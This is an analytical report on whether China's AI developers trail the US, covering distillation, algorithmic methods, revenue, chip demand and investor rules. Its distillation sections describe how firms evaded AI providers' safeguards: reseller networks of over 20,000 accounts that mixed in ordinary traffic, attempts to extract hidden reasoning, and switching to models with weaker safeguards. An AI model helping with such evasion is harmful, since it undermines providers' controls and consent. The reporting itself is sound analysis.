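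Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In September, Anthropic published much higher figures and named more companies.

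| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
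| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day, more than three times as many as Moonshot and about half as many as Alibaba.

Some of these exchanges were originally made for purposes other than training. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed customers Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some users of coding programs. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software and study model designs, which isn't copying in any of the four senses.

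The amounts are large for post-training and tiny for pre-training. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are nearly 30 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its Qwen experiment. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 50 trillion assumed earlier for K3's pre-training.

OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts, beginning in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts. Google has reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone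 their AI models*.

Outsiders can't check most of this, and both OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the firms they accuse. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Anthropic gives more detail, saying it matched technical records of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers.

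The American government agrees with them. In an April memo, the White House alleged an industrial-scale Chinese campaign, according to ASIS International. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including every company in the table except Xiaomi. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies thought Beijing probably knew about the campaigns. The government is hardly neutral either, and it may have relied partly on information from the companies.

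### What the Chinese documents show

Reuters found evidence independent of the accusers by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The findings, which AsiaOne published in November 2026, show that distillation of American models has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies have developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

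In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring and refining it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used plans generated by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate several agents on programming problems.

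AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers doing similar things.

These documents are good evidence that the practice is common, because Chinese researchers wrote them and had no reason to incriminate themselves. But the published examples mostly involve small or specialised models and older American teacher models, so they can't show how much Moonshot or DeepSeek gained from distillation in their flagship models.

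### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The official's claim assumes that the gap has narrowed. In general ability, the lag has risen and fallen since 2023 without a clear trend, so it makes more sense to ask how much longer it would have been without distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports an internal DeepSeek estimate from October that a complete cut-off would lengthen the company's lag to nine months, from between three and six. Distillation would then be shortening the lag substantially, by three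 to six months, but DeepSeek would still be within a year of the frontier without it. The article gives no source for the estimate, so it deserves little weight.

The quality of a company's models seems to depend heavily on what it does with distilled answers, not just on how many it collects. Anthropic detected over six times as many exchanges by Alibaba as by Moonshot between May and July, yet Moonshot's K3 was the strongest Chinese model that summer. Distillation could still have a large effect, because Anthropic may have missed some exchanges, and a small set of well-chosen answers can be more useful than a large, carelessly chosen one.

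The evidence that K3 was copied from US models is mixed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the best outputs of Claude Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic's September report supports the claim that Moonshot copied Claude, but the campaigns it describes targeted the older Opus models. The only attempt it describes on Fable was by Z.ai, which gave up because Fable's safeguards were too strong. OpenAI first noticed the campaign against its models less than two weeks before Moonshot released K3, probably too late for it to have made much difference to K3.

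McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its language resembles Fable's. Both are signs of distillation, but if Moonshot was still forwarding requests to Claude after K3 came out, some answers attributed to K3 may have been Claude's. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the downloaded weights. Even then, a model can learn to call itself Claude from the many conversations with Claude that people post online.

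K3's weak hacking scores, which The Decoder linked to distillation, are also ambiguous. Claude's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so answers collected from it would contain few examples. But in Anthropic's own experiments, distilling a frontier model could help a student model acquire dangerous hacking abilities even when the answers contained little about hacking. K3's successor matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks in October. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos, so Moonshot must have reached that level another way, which may have involved other American models.

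Distillation therefore looks like a substantial help, especially in post-training. Nobody has published a measurement that would justify calling it the main cause.

### The Chinese reply and Western practice

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the conduct could be intellectual-property theft. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no specific commitments. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not tell companies to use American models.

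Distillation is a standard technique, as the American agencies themselves say. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama, on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. McGuire says the frontier American companies distill only their own models. The dispute is about consent and the use of fraudulent accounts, which matter a great deal in judging whether Chinese companies have acted wrongly.

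Whether a follower has permission to learn from a stronger model matters less for explaining the lag. It can learn from one either way, an advantage the leader lacks, and this is one of the spillovers that can hold a lag steady. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

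### Four methods that others adopted

Other companies have adopted at least four methods from Chinese developers, which is evidence that these developers do not mainly copy. All four methods improve on earlier Western work.

DeepSeek's latent attention reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. Attention is the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the next one. Standard attention has many "heads", each of which weighs the earlier tokens differently, and it stores two lists of numbers per token for every head. With 128 heads and 128 numbers in each list, each layer stores 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek's version stores 576, about a 57th as many. Of these, 512 form a compressed list from which the model can reconstruct the lists for every head, and 64 encode the token's position. Google's earlier methods saved memory by making heads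 share their lists, which reduced quality somewhat. In DeepSeek's tests, latent attention performed slightly better than standard attention.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In OpenAI's older method, PPO, developers usually train a second model of similar size to predict how well each attempt should do. DeepSeek removed it. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training procedure compares each attempt with the others:

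advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers in Singapore later found that DeepSeek's version favoured long wrong answers and gave too much weight to very easy and very hard problems. Many developers now use corrected versions.

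DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long documents. In standard attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation, because the model compares every token with all earlier ones. DeepSeek added a small component that quickly scores the earlier tokens, so that the model applies full attention only to the 2,048 most relevant, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token document. The actual saving is smaller because the component must still score every earlier token, but DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced the method in September 2025. OpenAI had published a sparse design in 2019 that used fixed patterns to choose which tokens to compare.

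Moonshot improved Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the change so that a few directions don't dominate. The American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed Muon in 2024 and tested it on small models. Moonshot found that it worked less well in longer runs, and fixed this by gently shrinking the parameters during training and making the changes similar in size across layers. Moonshot reported matching AdamW with about 52% of the compute. It later added a limit on attention scores and trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 without training suddenly breaking down.

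| Method | Published by | Earlier work | Some of those who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Google's shared attention heads | Moonshot, Z.ai, France's Mistral |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | OpenAI's PPO | Alibaba, Mistral, Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | OpenAI's Sparse Transformer | Z.ai |
| Muon for large models | Moonshot, February 2025 | Jordan's original Muon | Z.ai, DeepSeek, America's Prime Intellect |

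The developers measured these savings themselves, and at least one of their figures may be too high. Researchers at Stanford carefully tuned and compared optimisers in 2025. The best optimisers of Muon's type were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on very small models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. That is well short of the near-doubling Moonshot reported, though Moonshot has since trained far larger models with Muon than the Stanford group could test.

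It is also hard to know whether the leading American companies use any of these methods, because they publish so little. OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025 used Google's approach to saving memory instead of DeepSeek's. American companies may have invented similar methods earlier and kept them secret.

An older example is clearer because Google and Meta described their designs. In 2021, Su Jianlin and colleagues at a company in Shenzhen published rotary position embedding, a way to represent each token's position in a text. Google used it in PaLM, one of the strongest models of 2022, and Meta used it in Llama. China had therefore originated at least one important technique before DeepSeek existed.

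### Whether any Chinese laboratory has opened a new direction

Latent attention, GRPO, sparse attention and Moonshot's work on Muon all let developers use less memory or compute for things they were already doing. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, led other developers to change their plans. It showed in September 2024 that a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length kept improving as OpenAI used more compute for training and for reasoning.

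DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model published with R1, comes closest to a new direction. DeepSeek trained it from a base model using only reinforcement learning with automatic checks, without first showing it any worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16% to 71%. OpenAI had kept its own method secret, so this was the first detailed public demonstration that such training worked on a large model. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said at the time that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that long reasoning improved results, so the approach was much less risky to try.

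Some people doubt that DeepSeek worked independently. Mahmood testified to Congress in April 2026 that R1 was the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. DeepSeek told the journal *Nature* that it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in its training data contained some. DeepSeek would have had trouble copying o1's reasoning, the part that mattered most, because OpenAI hid the full version from users. It could still have trained on other OpenAI answers.

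No Chinese developer has yet opened a research direction as important as the one OpenAI opened with o1. That is weaker evidence of a lasting handicap than it seems, because such advances are rare and most American companies haven't made one either. Google and Anthropic also followed OpenAI into reasoning models. Making existing methods more efficient is also a significant contribution. If better algorithms have driven most recent gains, as Jared Kaplan says, a method that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth as much as a cluster twice the size.

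### What the late 2026 crackdown can show

American companies made distillation harder in 2026. Anthropic improved its detection of suspicious requests, began summarising Claude's reasoning and now requires some users to prove their identity. If Chinese developers depended heavily on distillation, their progress should have slowed.

Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, has roughly three trillion parameters. It was due in November 2026 but is late. The Business Times reports that one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new American rule on overseas computing could push the release into 2027. That rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't have been the main reason the model wasn't ready that month.

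The safeguards also slowed Moonshot. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a person who says the company responded by turning to Google's and Meta's latest models. Z.ai had also switched models when Fable's safeguards frustrated its attempt to copy hacking skills. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A few careful companies can therefore make distillation harder, but they can't stop it while other companies' models are easier to copy.

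On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead. Z.ai built it on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. The design is apparently a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once and so does more calculation with the same parameters. Google researchers published a version of this idea in 2018. Independent results are weaker than Z.ai's claim suggests. GLM-5.4 scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, and its high cost per task would be expected from a looped design.

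Z.ai could still change a model's design and release it during the crackdown, as it did with GLM-5.4. That isn't evidence that Z.ai can do without American models, because the base model may already have been trained on Claude's outputs. Anthropic attributed millions of exchanges with Claude to Z.ai in June and July.

The delay of GLM-5.5 is equally hard to interpret. Only one of the two people who told Reuters about it blamed the safeguards. New models often run late for ordinary reasons, and this one is four times as large as its predecessor. If the safeguards did cause the delay, Z.ai had planned to train on outputs from American models. But a company that loses those outputs halfway through a project will be slower than one that planned without them, so the delay may exaggerate how much Z.ai needs distillation in the long run. A complete ban could also have a larger effect than the crackdown,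 which still left Chinese developers able to turn to other American models. GLM-5.5's distance from the frontier at release will be more informative than the delay, provided that Z.ai hasn't found another model to distill by then.

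## Whether weak demand and thin revenue hold China back

Chinese developers that lose access to American models' answers have to pay for more of their own research. Sales can cover that cost through a loop in which customers' payments buy computing power, developers use it to build better models, and better models bring in more payments. Gwern argued in *The State of Chinese AI* that this loop breaks in China because a gloomy economy discourages spending and interchangeable models leave almost no profit. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) adds that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software.

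The amount a company can spend on research out of its sales depends on three things:

money left for research = tokens sold × price per token × gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mostly the cost of running chips. Low use, low prices and high running costs would all leave Chinese developers short of money, but only low use would mean people in China don't want AI.

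### Why chips were cheap in 2024

Gwern attributed low chip prices mostly to weak demand, and renting chips was cheap too. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* found four small Chinese cloud companies charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight Nvidia A100s, according to TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024). The American price was about $10, Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA's AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper*.

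ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* summarises two Chinese magazines' investigations of the surplus. In 2023 so many companies were rushing to train models that some paid up to twice Nvidia's official price for chips. A year later most had given up training. By one unsourced count, developers were still training only about 10% of the 188 government-approved models. Customers' use of AI was growing quickly but didn't yet require all the chips no longer needed for training. In the first half of 2024, Chinese AI data centres sold or used only about a third of their available chip-hours.

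Rents were low partly because many of those chips were hard to use. Local governments and companies with no experience of running data centres had bought them hoping for a quick profit and put them wherever there was space. An Alibaba Cloud researcher described "fake" clusters, whose 10,000 chips were spread across several cities or buildings, and "pseudo" clusters, whose owners kept the chips in one place but never used them together on a single model.

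This supports Gwern's claims that China's chips were scattered and that few companies wanted to train frontier models. It is poor evidence that demand would stay weak, because some of the engineers quoted expected the surplus to end by mid-2025 as more people used AI.

By 2026 China was short of computing power for AI. H100 rents there rose by 20–30% between October 2025 and April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. A server with H200 chips that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use. In January Z.ai cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their earlier level and then raised prices, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). ByteDance switched off a Doubao phone feature over the Spring Festival holiday to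 free up chips.

Higher chip rents don't measure Chinese demand any better than low ones did. Memory and other parts had become more expensive, and chips were scarce elsewhere too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rents. Rationing is stronger evidence of demand, since a company with idle chips has no reason to turn customers away. But it shows only that people wanted more AI than companies could supply at the prices they charged, which were often very low.

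### How much people use Chinese AI

China's National Data Administration counted 100 billion tokens used per day in early 2024 and over 140 trillion in March 2026, or about 100,000 per day for every person in the country. Video generators and agents account for much of the growth, and an agent can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot. The number of people using AI has therefore grown far less than the number of tokens.

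Chinese AI assistants also have many users. Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen assistant 170 million and DeepSeek's 130 million, according to *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, Zhang's account of an October 2026 report by Epoch AI. In an Edelman survey cited by Fortune (2026), 87% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI.

The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to raise adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, lists manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration among the plan's sectors. Token counts don't measure how many people or companies use AI, or for what, so they can't show how close China is to these targets. The targets also count free users, so China could meet them without its developers earning much.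 Luong reports that Beijing subsidises access to models, which helps developers but also suggests that officials doubted customers would pay the full price.

Chinese models are popular abroad too. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in mid-July 2026, models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its users compare prices and switch models easily, while many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers buy directly from them. Chinese models handled about 18 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in June, less than 2% of the domestic volume China had reported in March.

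### What the use earns

The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that seven Chinese developers together had an annual revenue run rate of about $10.7 billion in mid-2026, compared with about $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. A run rate is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) lists most of the estimates by company. Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) gives Rhodium's gross margins for Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax. The last column below multiplies run rate by gross margin.

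| Company | Annual run rate | Gross margin | Left after serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | $42 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | | |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | | |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | | |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% | $470 million |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | | |
| MiniMax | $800 million | 18% | $140 million |
| DeepSeek | $500 million | 83% | $415 million |

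Anthropic's revenue is 36 times Z.ai's, but Anthropic has about 90 times as much left to spend on research, salaries and everything else. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost a year's combined revenue for all seven Chinese developers.

These figures are rough. The amounts for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access, not all of their AI revenue. Epoch AI's own estimate for DeepSeek is twice Rhodium's. Epoch AI also points out that when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue while OpenAI counts only its share, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison.

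Run rates also look much better than the companies' published accounts. Z.ai reported revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million) for the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Business Today's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). Its run rate of $1.8 billion implies $150 million a month, more than its revenue for that entire half-year. MiniMax's half-year revenue was $117 million, more than in all of 2025, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). Its August run rate implies almost as much revenue in one month as in the whole second quarter. Such jumps are possible, since MiniMax says its customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, but the next accounts will be a better test. Moonshot and DeepSeek don't publish accounts.

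Low prices explain much of the difference in revenue. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports that most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, while the strongest version of Claude costs $2 to $4. At $0.20 per task against $3, a Chinese company has to sell 15 times as many tasks to earn the same revenue. If all $10.7 billion had come from the tokens China was processing in March, developers would have earned about $0.21 per million tokens. Even K3's input tokens, which are cheaper than its output tokens, cost about 14 times as much.

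### Whether Chinese customers refuse to pay

MiniMax provides the best data on how many people pay for AI apps. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of its app users paid, roughly the same share as for ChatGPT. But they paid less. A standard subscription to its video generator starts at about 55 yuan ($8) a month, while ChatGPT Plus costs $20. The apps had a gross margin of under 5%. MiniMax gets about 61% of its revenue from abroad, so its figures are weak evidence of how people in China behave.

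Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese consumers and businesses pay for video generation, but income from other uses is weak. Huxiu attributes this to the type of customer. American AI companies sell to highly profitable software and financial firms, while many of China's business customers are manufacturers and wholesalers, which earn less and gain less from AI. If that is right, the weakness is structural, because a country can't change its industries quickly.

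A price war also keeps income down. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Xiaomi cut the price of one series of models by up to 99% in May 2026, and that Tencent's cloud business cut its prices for DeepSeek V4 by up to 97.5% in June. Margins can still be high at low prices. DeepSeek's income is small because its prices are very low, but its margin on sales of model access was 82.9% in the first seven months of the year. This is close to what its pricing implies. DeepSeek sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, so if the equipment lasts five years, it earns back its cost six times over, for a gross margin of 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

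Falling margins at other companies aren't always a result of the price war either. Z.ai's gross margin fell from 50% to 26% in a year, mainly because it moved away from installing custom models for governments and banks, a business that is profitable but hard to expand. Its margin on selling access to its models rose from 19% in 2025 to 25% in the first half of 2026, and revenue from those sales grew 28-fold over the year. Z.ai raised its prices during that period, so many of its customers were willing to pay more. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that other leading developers were raising prices too.

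Revenue also depends on how good the models are. A company whose model is months behind the best usually has to charge less for it, so thin revenue could be a result of the lag as well as a cause. Moonshot's K3 supports this explanation, because the company charged far more for it than Chinese developers usually do and still attracted more subscribers than it could serve.

### When open weights help and when they hurt

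Most of the popular Chinese models are open-weight, so other companies can sell access to them without paying the developer. Zhang describes what happened when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and offered the model on OpenRouter at half price. Twelve other companies were selling it within a day, and 26 by 15 September, eight of them for less than Z.ai charged. Use of the model on OpenRouter rose by 17% in 20 days, but Z.ai's share of it fell from 88% to 22%, so Z.ai was processing about 70% fewer tokens there.

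Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. That share probably applies to marketplaces like OpenRouter, because if it applied to DeepSeek's whole business, customers would be spending over $6 billion a year on its models.

Cloud companies benefit from open weights because they earn money from whichever model a customer chooses. Alibaba's platform offers models from Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek alongside Qwen and charges per token, according to The Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money*. A startup without a cloud business gets publicity, outside testing and perhaps some direct customers, but much of the income goes to companies like Alibaba.

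Moonshot tried to keep more of the income from K3. Its licence requires a separate deal with any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million. Moonshot was reportedly seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3 on their clouds. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights, so the licence may be hard to enforce.

K3's size may better protect Moonshot from competitors that host its open model. In a test cited by Zhou, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips processed about four million input and four million output tokens an hour. At a typical rental price, that costs $17.70 for a million of each. Moonshot charges $18. Large cloud companies can run models more cheaply, but a small competitor renting chips could barely undercut Moonshot. Releasing open weights therefore costs a developer the most revenue when its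 model is small and easy to run, as GLM-5.3 Flash is.

### Who pays for AI instead of customers

American developers don't pay for all their research from sales either. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend over $30 billion more a year than they take in, mostly on training, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Investors cover the difference, so thin revenue would matter less in China if Chinese investors were as willing to cover losses.

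Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. But these figures count only money that outside investors put into companies. They leave out government funds, which are especially important in China, and what companies like Alibaba, ByteDance and Google spend from their own profits. They would also exclude most of the hedge-fund money behind DeepSeek.

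Capital spending, mainly on data centres and chips, is less lopsided. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion in the United States. The US figure is just under six times the Chinese one, close to the seven-to-one gap in compute. Estimates for earlier years vary with the companies included. For 2025, Luong cites one of under $40 billion for China's main cloud companies and another of $98 billion for the whole country.

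Investors have also put more into Chinese AI since Stanford's figures. Companies raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) by selling shares in the first eight months of 2026. Investors value DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue run rate and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. They are willing to bet on Chinese developers, but those developers have so little revenue that they are still worth much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic could raise about $14 billion by selling 1% of its shares, while DeepSeek could raise about $700 million.

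China's internet giants have more money but are also under strain. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan left over in 2025 after running costs and capital spending, but in the first half of 2026 they spent 16 billion more than they brought in. Rhodium Group warns that their main businesses, such as online shopping and advertising, depend on Chinese households that are spending cautiously. A weak economy can therefore slow AI development even if AI is widely used. American technology giants' spare cash has shrunk as well, but they borrowed $163 billion in six months to keep building. Chinese companies have so far relied on bank loans and share sales rather than bonds, so they may still be able to borrow more.

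### Which weakness the structural view needs

Changes in chip supply partly test Gwern's view that nobody in China would want to pay for big data centres, even without the export controls. Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Alibaba, which designs its own and has better access to data centres abroad, was less affected. In 2026 Chinese factories produced more chips and Nvidia's H200 became easier to buy. Rhodium Group expects spending on AI infrastructure to double. Companies bought more chips when they could get them, which suggests that supply was holding them back more than demand was.

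However, companies will use many of those chips to serve customers, so buying them doesn't prove that a company wants to train a frontier model. Rhodium Group also thinks that both a lack of money and the chip shortage limit Chinese spending. Even if they could buy unlimited chips, Chinese developers would probably run short of money before they matched American spending.

Demand in China is therefore strong but brings in little revenue. This supports a weaker version of the structural view, in which the chip shortage is the main constraint now and a shortage of money would partly replace it if the export controls ended. Startups would be affected most. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $250 million, a quarter of Moonshot's annual revenue. Moonshot could pay for one with investors' help, but it couldn't match Anthropic, which is spending on compute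 and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, including the cost of serving customers.

ByteDance and Alibaba could come much closer. Neither needs its AI business to make money yet, and both already spend heavily on data centres. Low customer spending on AI would keep China behind after the controls ended only if these companies were also unwilling to put enough of their other profits into frontier research. Whether they would risk that money depends more on their managers and the government than on what customers pay for AI.

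## Whether institutions and fear of risk hold China back

Gwern's essay gives several reasons why people in China might not risk their money or careers on frontier research. Investors can make failed founders repay them, officials can turn on a successful one, and copying proven Western work is safer than trying something new.

### Founders who have to repay investors

Most Chinese venture capital deals let investors make the company, and often its founder, buy back their shares at an agreed return if the company misses a target, usually a deadline for going public. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, reports that over 90% of deals include these redemption rights and that about two thirds of these make founders personally liable.

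Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan, the company has five years to list, and the agreed return is 8% a year. If the company misses the deadline, the founder owes the fund 100 million × 1.08^5, or about 147 million yuan. An American founder in the same position would usually lose only the shares. In China, a court can seize the founder's property and restrict their travel, and no national bankruptcy law cancels an individual's debts.

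Investors sue founders partly because it is hard to recover money from the company. According to ECGI, a corporate governance research network, the company must first formally reduce its capital, which involves notifying creditors and getting shareholders' approval. Courts also enforce these clauses more readily against founders.

State funds supplied around 80% of the capital in China's venture capital market, three venture capital executives told Olcott (2024) in the *Financial Times*. The largest state-owned venture investor, Shenzhen Capital Group, had filed 41 lawsuits since 2023, 35 of them over shares that companies had failed to buy back. One manager admitted that few founders could pay but that the fund had to show its government investors it had tried. Some state investors also wanted fund managers to guarantee returns of 6–8% a year. Such guarantees suit venture capital poorly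 because one or two successes out of ten are supposed to pay for the failures.

Caixin (2024) reports a law firm's finding that investors won over 82% of these lawsuits but got all their money back in only 4.62%. The clauses can still deter people from founding companies, because a founder who can't pay faces the court's restrictions. One fund told Olcott that it had rejected a profitable, fast-growing company because the founder refused to accept personal liability.

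The data company IT Juzi counted 51,302 new startups in 2018 and only 1,202 in 2023. The real decline was probably smaller, because IT Juzi mainly counts startups with venture funding and many young companies haven't raised any yet. The clauses can't explain the whole decline, since the economy had also slowed and American investors had largely left. But venture firms were clearly shrinking. Source Code Capital, an investor in ByteDance, cut a third of its 150 staff in 2023.

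The leading AI companies have nevertheless raised a lot of money. Z.ai and MiniMax together raised over $1 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. A listing also removes the most common reason for investors to demand their money back.

In June, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The terms strongly favoured Liang. According to 杨 (2026, *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*), most investors bought into a partnership that he manages, received no votes and can't sell for five years.

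Founders who raise dollars through offshore companies also tend to avoid personal liability. In Gunderson Dettmer's *Head of China Practice, Zhen Liu, Interviewed by Mergermarket*, the lawyer Zhen Liu said that 99% of the offshore deals Liu had handled didn't include it, though a few dollar investors had begun to ask for it. Personal liability therefore falls mostly on founders who depend on yuan funds, and least on those investors are competing to back.

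A country's lag depends on its best developer, so a few well-funded exceptions could be enough to keep China close. But fewer startups means a lower chance of producing the next exception. The real odds are unknown, but if each startup had a 2% chance of becoming a leading laboratory, 100 startups would give an 87% chance of at least one, and 20 startups would give only 33%.

### Political risk

In November 2020 Beijing cancelled the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Officials summoned Jack Ma for questioning, and a wider campaign against technology companies followed. "There is no good reason to start a company," a Shanghai founder told Olcott four years later. Still, founders started the AI companies MiniMax in late 2021, during the campaign, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023.

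Since August 2023, companies have also had to follow national rules on generative AI. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The national rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, so developers can train and test a model before registering it.

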